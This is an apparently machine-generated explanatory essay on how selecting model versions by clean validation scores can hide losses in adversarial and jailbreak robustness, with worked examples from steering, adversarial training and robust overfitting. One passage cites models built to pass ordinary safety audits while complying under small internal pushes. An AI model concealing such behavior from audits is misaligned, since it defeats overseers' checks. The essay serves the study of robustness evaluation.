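# How in-distribution model selection hides the adversarial costs of safety interventions

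## What is chosen, and on what data

Model selection is the step in machine learning at which a developer picks one of several versions of a system by its scores on data held back from training. A safety intervention is a change to a model or its training meant to make its behavior safer or its refusals more accurate. It almost always has several versions, because its settings can vary and its training produces intermediate models, so the developer must choose which one to release.

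Chat models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which researchers call overrefusal. Goyal and Daumé III (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, give the example of a user who is refused after asking how to make a realistic-looking prop knife for a play. Suppose a developer has a fix that works at several strengths. At a low strength the model still refuses the prop knife request, and at a high one it may start to help people with real weapons. The developer therefore runs every version on harmless requests that sound alarming and on truly harmful ones, and ships the version that best balances answering the first kind with refusing the second. This procedure doesn't test how the model responds to users who try to trick it, as some will.

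Four choices of this kind come up often in the research. Developers choose which checkpoint to keep, a checkpoint being a copy of the model saved at one point in training; a long run can leave dozens. They also choose the coefficient, a number that sets how strongly an intervention acts while the model runs. They choose between reward models, which are trained on preference data to score responses and then serve as the target when training another model. Sometimes they choose between whole methods, as when a team compares several published defenses and adopts the one with the best results.

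The measurements come mostly from three settings. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs that an attack has altered, so it learns to handle them. In activation steering, they leave the model's weights unchanged and add a direction (the steering vector), multiplied by the coefficient, to its internal activations at run time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward model to people's preferences between responses, then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

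### Held-out data, and why it usually works

*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) describes the standard practice of dividing the available data into three parts: a training set for fitting the model, a validation set for tuning and comparing candidates, and a test set for estimating how well the winner will do on new data. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until that final estimate, because the candidate that wins a comparison has usually benefited from some luck, so its winning score overstates its quality.

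Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, uses archers to illustrate the role of luck in selection. A coach lets each archer shoot once and sends the one with the best shot to a competition. Each poor archer has a small chance of hitting the bullseye, but if the coach tries out enough of them, one probably will and will take a better archer's place.

More shots per archer cure this, and a short calculation shows how fast. Let there be *k* candidates, fixed in advance, and *n* validation examples that each candidate gets right or wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that one candidate's validation score misses its true score by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Adding this up over all the candidates gives a chance of at most 2k·e^(−2nε²) that any of them is off by so much. Setting that chance to 5% and solving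 for ε gives

ε = √( ln(2k / 0.05) / 2n ).

With 10,000 examples, ε is about 1.8 percentage points for 20 candidates and about 2.4 for 2,000. Searching a hundred times as many candidates increases ε only slightly because ε depends on the logarithm of their number. The winner's score and the score of the truly best candidate are each off by at most ε, so the winner is at most 2ε worse than the best.

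Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, did a sharper version of this calculation for ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 validation images. If the models had typical accuracy for the benchmark, a researcher could score 257,397 of them and still have a 95% chance that every score was within one percentage point of the model's true accuracy.

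This holds only if the candidates are fixed before anyone sees the scores. In practice people use the scores to design the next candidate, and in the worst case the error then grows like √(k/n), which is much faster. This worst case seems to be rare. When researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a smaller image benchmark, scores generally dropped, but models that had done better on the old data also did better on the new. Mania and colleagues attribute this partly to similarity between models. Across 66 ImageNet models, two models were on average both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their mistakes had been independent. Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) compared the public rankings that contestants could watch with final rankings on data used only once, in more than a hundred competitions on the platform Kaggle, and found little evidence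 of substantial overfitting.

Choosing on held-out data has a good record, but the argument for it depends on where the data come from. Validation examples are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training data, under the same conditions, as in a random split of one pool. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines out-of-distribution data as data collected at a different time and possibly under different conditions. Clean validation data are in-distribution and involve no attacker, but Vassilev and colleagues note that adversarial examples, inputs modified to make a model misbehave, may also lie inside the training distribution, as well as outside it. A jailbreak, a prompt meant to get around a model's restrictions, can consist of ordinary English, but it differs from a validation example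 because someone went looking for it.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far luck can distort the archers' trial scores, but it doesn't help if the trial takes place in still air and the competition in a gale, where a different archer may be the best. In *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) state that validation must roughly preserve the order of the candidates in deployment. Deployment can be much harder than validation as long as that order holds. If the order changes, a larger validation set only identifies the wrong candidate with more confidence.

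### Measuring a model under attack

For language models, the usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, altered by an attack, that the model answers harmfully. A judge, often a language model, decides whether each answer is harmful. The rate depends heavily on how many tries the attacker gets, and *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) distinguishes several versions of it. One averages over all attempts at a request. Another counts a request as broken if any of *N* attempts succeeds, and a third counts it as broken if any of several variants of the attack succeeds. For example, if each of ten attempts has an independent 10% chance of success, the average version gives 10% and the any-of-ten version gives about 65%.

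For classifiers, the corresponding measure is robust accuracy, the share of inputs the classifier still labels correctly after an attacker has perturbed them within a set limit. Higher robust accuracy is better, so an attack success rate has to be subtracted from 100 to put the two on the same scale.

It also matters whether the attacker knows what they are attacking. An adaptive attack is designed or tuned against the specific system being tested. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that the attacker builds the attack after the developer has completely specified the defense, and that the attack must account for any later changes to the defense. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) states that resisting attacks that ignore the defense is necessary but not sufficient.

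Checkpoints of the same model are slightly different defenses, so an attack tuned against one may make the others look more robust than they are. A fair comparison requires putting the same effort into attacking each checkpoint, which quickly becomes a lot of work.

### The cost of a choice

A system's operating point is the settings it is deployed with, such as the checkpoint, a coefficient, and a filter threshold. Robustness is a property of the operating point more than of the method. For example, steering has an attack success rate only at a given strength on a given model.

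Suppose a developer has three candidates, with these invented scores out of 100:

| Candidate | Clean validation score | Score under attack |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92 | 40 |
| B | 91 | 60 |
| C | 90 | 70 |

A developer who selects by clean score ships A, although C is the most robust candidate. The selection cost is the most robust candidate's score under attack minus the chosen candidate's, which here is 70 − 40 = 30 points. In exchange, the developer gains two points on clean data, and even that gain may be partly noise. With 1,000 validation examples, the standard error of a score near 92 is about 0.9 points, so A's lead over B could easily be chance.

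Selection cost is related to regret in learning theory, which, as Seldin defines it, compares an algorithm's performance with that of the best rule in hindsight from a restricted set. Selection cost also depends on a restricted set, because it compares the chosen model only with the other candidates. If all three candidates had scored 40 under attack, the selection cost would be zero, but the developer would still be shipping a fragile model.

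Noise in the attacked scores also tends to inflate this gap, because the gap can never fall below zero and the candidate that looks most robust has probably benefited from noise. As with clean data, the developer can correct for this by picking the most robust candidate on one set of attacked examples and measuring the gap on another.

Picking one of the three candidates at random would give an average of 56.7 points under attack, 13.3 points worse than the best candidate. The clean rule does worse than random choice in this table because it ranks the candidates in exactly the reverse of their order under attack.

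A can still be a reasonable choice in some cases. No candidate in the table beats another on both columns, and Vassilev and colleagues say that organizations facing such trade-offs may have to decide which property to put first. A developer whose model will serve only trusted users might reasonably choose A for its two extra points on clean data. However, the clean rule selects A without using the second column.

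### Three claims that are easy to confuse

It's tempting to look at candidate A's 40 and blame the selection. That would be too quick. Suppose the original model, before any intervention, scored 75 under the same attack. Shipping A then loses 35 points, and the loss splits in two:

75 − 40 = (75 − 70) + (70 − 40) = 5 + 30.

The intervention causes a loss of five points even at its most robust setting, and the other 30 come from the choice of setting. If the attacked scores were 40, 41 and 42 instead, the total loss would still be 35 points, but 33 would come from the intervention and only two from the choice. A developer who tests only the original model and the shipped one cannot tell these situations apart.

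A claim that an intervention has an adversarial cost compares a model with the intervention to one without it, so supporting the claim requires attacking both models with comparable effort.

To show that clean validation misses this cost, a study also needs clean scores on the same behavior that the attack targets. A team that never checks whether its model still refuses harmful requests has skipped an ordinary test, so a failure it discovers later is weak evidence about the limits of clean data. The test has to be one that a careful team would run and the model would pass. Goyal and Daumé III meet this standard. They gave steered and unsteered models harmful requests both plainly and with jailbreak text in front, and refusals mostly held up on the plain requests but weakened on the jailbreak versions. *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails* (Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues, 2026) shows that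 such a gap can be extreme, though in models built for the purpose. These models got the same verdict as their originals in ordinary audits, but a small push on their internal activations made them comply.

Neither experiment shows whether selection makes the loss of adversarial robustness larger. Goyal and Daumé III chose each steering coefficient from five values by its results on clean validation data, then compared the resulting model with the unsteered one. Another of the five values might have held up much better under jailbreaks, or all of them might have done about as badly. Finding out would require choosing from the same candidates by two different rules and attacking both of the selected models.

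Nagarsekar and colleagues ran a comparison of this form in computational biology, with no attacker involved. In each repetition they trained 48 networks with different settings, then compared the networks picked by several selection rules with a random pick and the best of the 48 in hindsight. They trained every network for a fixed 100 passes through the data, without early stopping, which would have let validation scores affect each candidate before the comparison between rules began. On a protein task where the networks had to predict for fitter variants than any they had trained on, the network chosen by validation had a mean squared error of 22.92, and the best of the 48 had 20.58. Choosing by validation therefore added 2.34 to the error compared with the best available choice.

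Other comparisons without an attacker differ on how much the selection rule matters. *Change is Hard* (2023), a benchmark study of models that do badly on some subgroups, cites a drop of over 20% in accuracy on the worst-served group when developers choose by average validation accuracy. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets with real-world shifts, reports that models chosen on out-of-distribution validation data did about as well on shifted data as those chosen on in-distribution data, or better. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found that choosing on in-distribution data worked better on a different set of benchmarks.

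## When clean scores predict robustness and when they do not

How much a developer loses by choosing on clean scores depends largely on the correlation, ρ, between the candidates' clean scores and their scores under attack. It ranges from −1 to 1, and is positive if candidates that do better on clean data also tend to do better under attack, and negative if they tend to do worse. The three invented candidates in the previous section, which ranked in reverse order under attack, have a correlation of −0.98.

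### The expected result of choosing by clean score

Take K candidates whose attacked scores have an average of μ and a standard deviation of σ. Let C be a candidate's clean score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average candidate. If clean and attacked scores are jointly normal, the candidate's attacked score A is

A = μ + σ( ρC + √(1 − ρ²) · E ),

where E is a standard normal variable independent of C. It stands for everything about robustness that the clean score leaves out. The developer picks the candidate with the largest C. E plays no part in that choice, so its average for the winner is zero, as it is for any other candidate. The largest of K standard normal values has an average of m(K), which is about 1.16 for K = 5, 1.87 for K = 20 and 2.51 for K = 100. Putting m(K) in place of C gives

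expected attacked score of the chosen candidate = μ + ρσ·m(K).

A random pick would average μ, and the most robust candidate averages μ + σ·m(K). The expected selection cost is therefore (1 − ρ)σ·m(K). With 20 candidates and a σ of 10 points, the results are:

| ρ | Chosen candidate, compared with average | Most robust candidate, compared with average | Expected selection cost |
|---|---|---|---|
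| 0.5 | +9.3 | +18.7 | 9.3 |
| 0 | 0 | +18.7 | 18.7 |
| −0.5 | −9.3 | +18.7 | 28.0 |

At ρ = 0.5, the clean rule beats a random pick but achieves only half of the possible gain. At ρ = 0, it does no better than random, and it does worse only when the correlation is negative. In that case, choosing from more candidates makes the result worse. At ρ = −0.5, the chosen candidate is on average 5.8 points below the mean with 5 candidates and 12.5 points below it with 100. A developer who saves more checkpoints to find a better model would then end up with a more fragile one.

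The formula treats the candidates as independent draws from one population. Neighboring checkpoints of a training run are nearly the same model, so 100 of them vary less than 100 separate models, and m(K) is too large for them. The formula also assumes a straight-line relationship between clean and attacked scores. If attacked scores rise with clean scores up to a point and then fall, ρ over all the candidates can be positive even though the selected model is in the range where attacked scores fall. Accuracy also can't go below zero, so if a group of models averages 5% robust accuracy, none of them can be 9.3 points below average.

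Clean scores also contain noise. If a share *r* of the variance in measured clean scores comes from real differences between candidates, the correlation shrinks to √r times its true value. With *r* = ½, the 9.3-point gain and the 9.3-point loss in the table both shrink to 6.6 points. Noise makes selection more like a random pick, which hurts when the true correlation is positive and helps when it is negative.

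This calculation assumes that chance errors in the clean scores are independent of those in the attacked scores. If the developer attacks the same examples used for clean validation, a candidate that scored well on them by chance may do so again under attack, which would make the measured correlation too high.

### An inflated score is a different error

As with the archers in the previous section, the winner's clean score is partly luck. Suppose the true scores of 20 candidates have a standard deviation of one point, and so does the measurement noise. The winner's measured score will then average 2.6 points above the mean, but its true score will average only 1.3 points above. The other 1.3 points are luck and will disappear on a fresh sample of clean data. Decision analysts call this inflation the optimizer's curse, and it occurs even if each individual estimate is unbiased.

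The curse makes a developer too optimistic about the score they selected on, whereas choosing a fragile candidate is a mistake about a score they never looked at. Either can happen without the other. An unlimited validation set removes the luck that causes the curse, but the loss from a negative correlation between clean and robust scores is then at its largest. If all the candidates were equally robust, no choice could be more fragile than another, but the winner's clean score would still be inflated. Testing on fresh clean data corrects the inflated score but does not measure fragility. A later section gives a measured case of the curse from safety routing.

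### Equal clean scores, different behavior

Clean scores can be almost uncorrelated with robustness when clean data don't determine how a model behaves on other data. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many models with equally good held-out scores. These models may behave very differently on other data, and arbitrary details such as the random seed determine which one the developer gets.

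They trained a ResNet-50 image classifier on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the seed. Accuracy on clean images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Clean accuracy did not clearly correlate with accuracy on pixelated images or on images with other corruptions, since every 95% confidence interval included zero. If the true correlation ρ is zero for pixelation, then by the formula the most accurate of the 50 models on pixelated images would beat the model with the best clean score by about 5.4 points on those images, on average.

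With 50 models, such an interval reaches nearly 0.3 in each direction, so a modest correlation could have gone unnoticed. D'Amour and colleagues got a tighter estimate from 1,000 linear models that predict eye pressure from genetic data. Each model used a different selection from groups of nearly interchangeable genetic variants. The rank correlation between the models' scores on British and non-British participants was only 0.135 (interval 0.07 to 0.20).

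The differences in clean accuracy between the 50 image classifiers may have been noise. Their spread was typical of errors falling on the models at random (p = 0.203). On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show objects in varied settings and positions, the spread was larger than chance would plausibly produce (p = 0.002). Picking the best of the 50 by clean accuracy would therefore have been close to choosing at random between models that differed on other images. Reward models can be underspecified in the same way, as a later section describes.

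Unlike pixelation, which is the same for every model, an attack can be designed against a particular one. D'Amour and colleagues analyze a simple neural network with a random first layer that stays fixed during training. Two such networks with different first layers have practically the same clean error. A small shift of the inputs, designed against one network, triples its error and barely affects the other. The other network is not more robust, though, because it has a weak direction of its own. An attacker who targets each network separately should do about equally well against both. The adversarial cost would then be large, but σ and the selection cost would be close to zero.

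### Features that an attacker can flip

When a problem is underspecified, a robust model can be among those with the best clean scores. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a structural conflict, in which a model has to rely on an unstable feature to get the best clean score. They cite a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink may have carried information from the doctor's examination that was missing from the rest of the image, in which case a model that ignored it would have lost clean accuracy.

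Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, built a simple example of such a conflict. A classifier guesses a label that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. It sees one strong feature, which equals the label 95% of the time, and *d* weak features. Each weak feature is the label times a small number η, plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.

With *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature matches the label's sign only 51.2% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 cuts the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01. The average then typically lies three standard deviations on the correct side of zero, and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time, so the weak features together predict the label better than the strong one does.

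An attacker who can change every feature by up to 0.06, twice η, can move the center of each weak feature from 0.03 on the correct side of zero to 0.03 on the wrong side. The sign of the average is then wrong 99.9% of the time, even though each change is much smaller than the feature's ordinary noise. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 cannot flip its sign, and a classifier that uses only that sign still has 95% accuracy.

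Consider a family of classifiers for this problem. Each takes the average of the weak features divided by its standard deviation, adds *a* times the sign of the strong feature, and answers with the sign of the total. A larger *a* means more reliance on the strong feature. Their accuracies follow from the normal distribution:

| *a* | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 0.6% |
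| 2 | 99.2% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 95.8% | 79.9% |
| 6 | 95.0% | 94.9% |

A developer who selects by clean accuracy chooses the first version, which gains about five points of clean accuracy over the last one but loses 94 points of robustness.

Tsipras and colleagues prove that a more sophisticated classifier wouldn't help much. On these data, 99% clean accuracy implies at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% implies at most 76%. In 95% of cases, the attack makes an example labeled +1 look like a clean example labeled −1 whose strong feature is wrong. Such misleading examples make up 5% of the clean data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy errs on 1% of the data, so even if all its errors fall on the misleading examples, it mislabels only a fifth of them. It labels an attacked example correctly only where it would mislabel the matching clean one, so it gets at most a fifth of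 the 95% right, or 19%.

The proof applies to data constructed so that no classifier can be both very accurate and robust, and the tradeoff may be milder on real data. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on small samples of handwritten digits, adversarial training raised clean accuracy. This benefit faded with more data, and on the full datasets adversarial training lowered clean accuracy.

Even when the data puts clean and robust accuracy in conflict, selecting on clean accuracy reduces robustness only if some of the candidates are robust. In the same toy problem, a standard linear classifier trained without attacks gets over 99% clean accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. If all of a developer's candidates come from ordinary training, they will all be about equally fragile. The 94-point loss arises only when the candidates include robust models, which adversarial training can produce.

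*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) studies a similar linear model with a core feature and several shortcuts, features that predict the label in training but may not in deployment. If the core feature is sometimes wrong, the shortcuts add information, and a model that ignores them gains robustness but loses clean accuracy. If the core feature is never wrong, a model that uses it alone can match the clean accuracy of one that also uses shortcuts, which is another case of underspecification. Alavi also points out that two causal structures can generate identical training data but differ in which feature is stable, so no amount of clean validation data could distinguish them.

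### The evidence for a strong positive correlation

Toy models show what can happen, but the largest measurements of real classifiers mostly support selecting models by their clean scores. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbor methods to modern neural networks, and compared their clean accuracy with their accuracy on shifted (out-of-distribution) data, with no attacker involved.

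When accuracies were rescaled to stretch differences near 0% and 100%, plotting models' shifted accuracy against their clean accuracy often gave close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.7% of the variance in shifted accuracy for 1,060 CIFAR-10 models tested on a newly collected version of that benchmark, and 98.4% for 162 models that classified satellite images from later years. On CIFAR-10, changing the length of training or the training settings moved models along the line rather than off it. With correlations this high, choosing by clean score is close to the best possible rule, and Miller and colleagues recommend it for shifts where the line holds.

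The same paper also reports shifts where clean accuracy does not reliably predict accuracy on the shifted data. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, models with 95% clean accuracy scored between about 50% (chance) and 95% on images from a new hospital. On CIFAR-10 images with plain Gaussian noise added, the linear fit between clean and shifted accuracy explained only 44% of the variance in shifted accuracy.

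The difference from D'Amour and colleagues' results may come partly from how widely the models' clean scores vary. Suppose each candidate's shifted accuracy is its clean accuracy minus a constant, plus random scatter with a standard deviation of one point. If the candidates' clean scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, ρ is 0.995. Among finalists whose clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, ρ is only 0.10, even though the relationship and the scatter are the same.

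Miller and colleagues' models ranged from weak to very strong, while the 50 ResNets were almost tied. The last few checkpoints of a run are more like the ResNets, so a correlation measured across thousands of varied models is a poor guide for choosing between them. The choice may also matter less: with one point of scatter, the expected loss from selection among 20 such checkpoints is under two points. On Camelyon17, where the scatter is far larger, the loss could be much higher.

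### Negative correlations, and how studies miss them

A narrow range of models can bring a correlation close to zero but cannot by itself make it negative. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found negative correlations on Camelyon17. They took ten networks pretrained with different seeds, retrained only the last layer for one to ten passes through the data, and plotted each network's results separately. In nearly all the plots, higher clean accuracy went with lower accuracy at the new hospital.

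The models differed little in clean accuracy, so Teney and colleagues also trained thousands of versions with a method that pushes models to rely on different features. These versions covered a much wider range of clean accuracy. Shifted accuracy rose with clean accuracy up to a peak and then fell, the pattern that a single ρ can hide.

The falling trend disappeared when they put all ten networks in one plot and kept only the models retrained for ten passes. The remaining models formed a vertical band, with similar clean accuracy but very different shifted accuracy. An earlier large study had published a similar plot and reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Researchers who keep only the models with the best clean accuracy get the same result, because they discard the models that could have revealed a negative correlation.

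*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that a method for handling shifted data is incomplete without a strategy for model selection. Teney and colleagues' results indicate that this strategy also limits what a study can discover about the method.

Teney and colleagues used ordinary training methods and found inverse patterns, to different extents, in four of five further datasets. On two of them, stopping training at the pass with the best clean accuracy meant giving up shifted accuracy. They acknowledge that it is hard to estimate how often such cases occur.

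The correlation between clean and shifted accuracy can depend on which test examples are averaged. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for subsets where this correlation was negative. They trained 1,800 chest X-ray classifiers and tested them on images from a separate hospital dataset. The correlation was 0.86 over all 71,433 images but −0.60 on a subset of 55,000. For classifiers of toxic comments, a task close to safety filtering, a subset containing about half of the test comments had a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

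Anyone who searches for negative correlations will find some by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subsets using one group of models and measured the correlations on another. Random subsets kept a strong positive correlation. Subsets of the most frequently misclassified examples had correlations near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlations.

The size of the effect varied widely. In PACS, a dataset of pictures in different artistic styles, the largest such subset held only 6% of the images. Vision-language models not trained on the specific tasks generally showed strong positive correlations even on the selected subsets. Salaudeen and colleagues caution against calling those models robust, because the clean and shifted images may both have differed from the models' training data, or both resembled it.

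Whether clean scores predict robustness seems to depend on whether the features that raise clean accuracy still predict the label in the new data. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on unstable features. Under those conditions, the strong positive correlation between accuracy on the original and shifted data should disappear. Most leading benchmarks still show it, so Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks lack the harmful shifts they are supposed to test. If so, the correlations are real, but many of them come from mild tests.

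*ODP-Bench* (2025), which evaluates algorithms for predicting accuracy on shifted data, points to the same cause. The algorithms worked when subgroups came from the categories themselves but failed when they came from attributes with a strong but unreliable link to the label. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can also turn the correlation negative. Larger datasets didn't fix this and sometimes made it worse.

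### From natural shifts to attackers

Miller and colleagues' theory of why the lines are straight also explains why an attack can break them. They model each class of data as a round cloud of points in *d* dimensions, and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction. A linear classifier is sensitive to movement along only one direction. When *d* is large, a random movement is almost perpendicular to that direction, so it hardly affects any given classifier. The shift also changes the spread of the clouds and the distance between them, but this affects all the classifiers in a similar way, which keeps them on a line.

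In 100,000 dimensions, typically only about 0.3% of a random perturbation lies along the classifier's sensitive direction. An attacker who knows the classifier can aim the whole perturbation in that direction, which makes its effect about 300 times as large. The proof requires the shift to be independent of the models, and Miller and colleagues note that the relationship can become highly nonlinear without this condition.

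Results from adversarial training also suggest that performance on natural shifts is a poor guide to robustness against attacks. Miller and colleagues cite earlier work in which adversarial training and other robustness methods did no better than ordinary training on several natural shifts. The difference is large under attack, where ordinary models usually have little or no robustness and several training methods provide a meaningful amount. A developer who tested only on natural shifts would have little reason to prefer the adversarially trained model.

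Teney and colleagues place attacks at the extreme end of an informal scale of shift sizes. Size here has to mean the change in what the features predict, not the change in the inputs. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, the attacker moves each feature by only 0.06 but reverses what 10,000 of them predict.

Still, a negative correlation under natural shift is a useful warning, because it suggests that some of the candidates' clean accuracy comes from features that can become misleading, and an attacker can search for inputs where they do. A positive correlation is less informative about attacks, because it averages over inputs that nobody selected to make the models fail. The chest X-ray result shows how much the mix of inputs matters, and an attacker doesn't have to send the full mix that produced the correlation of 0.86.

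Developers therefore have to estimate ρ by attacking their own candidates, and a handful of candidates gives only a rough estimate. With ten independent candidates, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with true values from about −0.63 to 0.63. If σ is 10 points, the expected score under attack for the model with the best clean score could be anywhere from 9.7 points below average to 9.7 points above.

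## Choosing when to stop adversarial training

A single run of adversarial training produces many candidate models, because the developer can save a checkpoint after every epoch (one pass through the training data). Researchers often test these checkpoints both on clean data and under attack, so the choice of when to stop is one of the few for which both scores are available.

### Training against an attacker

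Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce its loss ℓ, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Adversarial training instead tries to reduce the loss on the worst version of each example that an attacker could make:

min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over δ in Δ of ℓ( f(xᵢ + δ; θ), yᵢ ) ]

Here xᵢ is a training image, yᵢ is its label, f is the network, and δ is the attacker's change to the image, chosen from the set Δ of allowed changes. In much of this research, the attacker can change each color value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Researchers write this limit as 8/255.

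Nobody can solve the inner maximization exactly for a large network, so developers approximate it with an attack called projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a small random change to the image. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each color value, which shows whether raising or lowering that value would make the prediction worse. It then moves every value a little in the worse direction, for example by 2, and pulls back any value that has moved more than the limit of 8 from its original. After about ten steps, the developer updates the network's weights to reduce the loss on the altered image. The developer then runs a new attack on the next batch of images, using the updated network.

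Each PGD step requires another gradient computation, so adversarial training with PGD takes roughly ten times as much computation as ordinary training. PGD is also used to test models, but it can only overstate their robustness, because a better attack may succeed on images where PGD fails.

### Robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, training for longer rarely makes a network worse on new data, so developers commonly train for as long as they can and keep the final network. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that this habit reduces robustness in adversarial training. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten at epochs 100 and 150. Shortly after the first cut, the network's robust error on test images (100 minus its robust accuracy) fell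 to 43.2%. It then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even though robust error on the training images kept falling. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting.

The table gives their results for PGD training on four image datasets. The perturbation limit was 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on the other three. The final figures are averages over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Clean error, most robust checkpoint | Clean error, final | Robust error, most robust checkpoint | Robust error, final |
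|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10.2% | 10.0% | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.9% | 13.4% | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 47.3% | 45.9% | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 37.0% | 50.5% | 62.7% | 85.5% |

On SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a developer choosing between these two checkpoints by clean error would pick the final one. On CIFAR-10, that choice lowers clean error by half a point but raises robust error by 8.2 points. On ImageNet, clean error also got much worse, so the developer would pick the more robust checkpoint. Rice and colleagues report 12 combinations of dataset, training method and type of attack, and the final checkpoint had the lower clean error in eight of them.

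These figures compare only two points in each run. A rule based on clean performance that could pick any of 200 checkpoints might have chosen a different one and lost less or more robustness. The most robust checkpoint was also chosen in hindsight on the test set, which slightly overstates its robustness.

Even the final CIFAR-10 network correctly classifies 48.6% of attacked images, whereas a network given ordinary training has almost no robustness. Adversarial training therefore does not make the network more vulnerable to attack in this case. Choosing a poor checkpoint only loses part of the robustness that adversarial training adds.

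Attacking held-out images reveals robust overfitting, which is not visible on the training images because the network's robustness on them keeps improving. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, attacked them throughout the training of a smaller network, and kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust error on them. Its robust error on the test set was 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

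This result is surprisingly good for so few images, since a robust error measured on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.6 points. A small validation set can work here because it is only used to find a dip in a curve that later rises by several points. Scoring every checkpoint on the same images also cancels some of the noise.

Rice and colleagues tried several other remedies, including penalties on large weights and two ways of altering the training images. Training to the end with any of these remedies did no better than early stopping. Smoother learning-rate schedules smoothed the error curve but didn't prevent the error from rising. Larger networks were more robust but still overfitted. The largest had a robust error of 41.8% at its best checkpoint and 48.8% at the end.

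Adding 500,000 images labeled by another classifier largely removed the upward trend in robust error, but the error still fluctuated across epochs over a range of almost ten percentage points. The best checkpoint had a robust error of 40.2%, while the last few averaged 47.1%, so the choice of checkpoint still mattered a great deal.

### How early stopping erased a lead

By 2020, several newer training methods appeared to outperform PGD training. One of the best known was TRADES, whose training objective explicitly trades off clean error against robust error. Its published robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4%, compared with 51.4% for PGD training at the end of a full run.

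Rice and colleagues found that the TRADES result depended on taking an early checkpoint, chosen by its robustness on the test set. The public TRADES code also stopped training one epoch after the first cut in the learning rate, close to the point where robustness peaks. When they ran TRADES to the end, it overfitted as well:

| Training method | Robust error, most robust checkpoint | Robust error, final |
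|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| TRADES | 45.0% | 50.6% |

An early TRADES checkpoint beats a fully trained PGD network by 6.4 points. When both methods stop at their best checkpoint, PGD is ahead by 1.8 points, and when both run to the end, TRADES is ahead by 0.8. Most of the apparent progress therefore came from stopping early, which developers could also have done with PGD.

### Catastrophic overfitting

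Because PGD training is slow, some developers train with a single-step attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). In its simplest form, FGSM moves every color value by the full limit in the direction that increases the loss. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, showed that single-step training can make a network about as robust as PGD training does if the attack starts from a random change. They also found that it often fails through what they call catastrophic overfitting, in which a reasonably robust network can drop to 0% accuracy under PGD within a couple of epochs while still classifying FGSM-attacked images correctly.

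They trained several single-step variants on CIFAR-10 and tested them with a 50-step PGD attack, restarted ten times from different random changes:

| Starting point and step size of the training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image, 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Unaltered image, 8/255, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% |
| Change from the previous batch, 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
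| Random change, 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random change, 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random change, 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| Random change, 16/255, stopped early | 70.93% | 40.38% |

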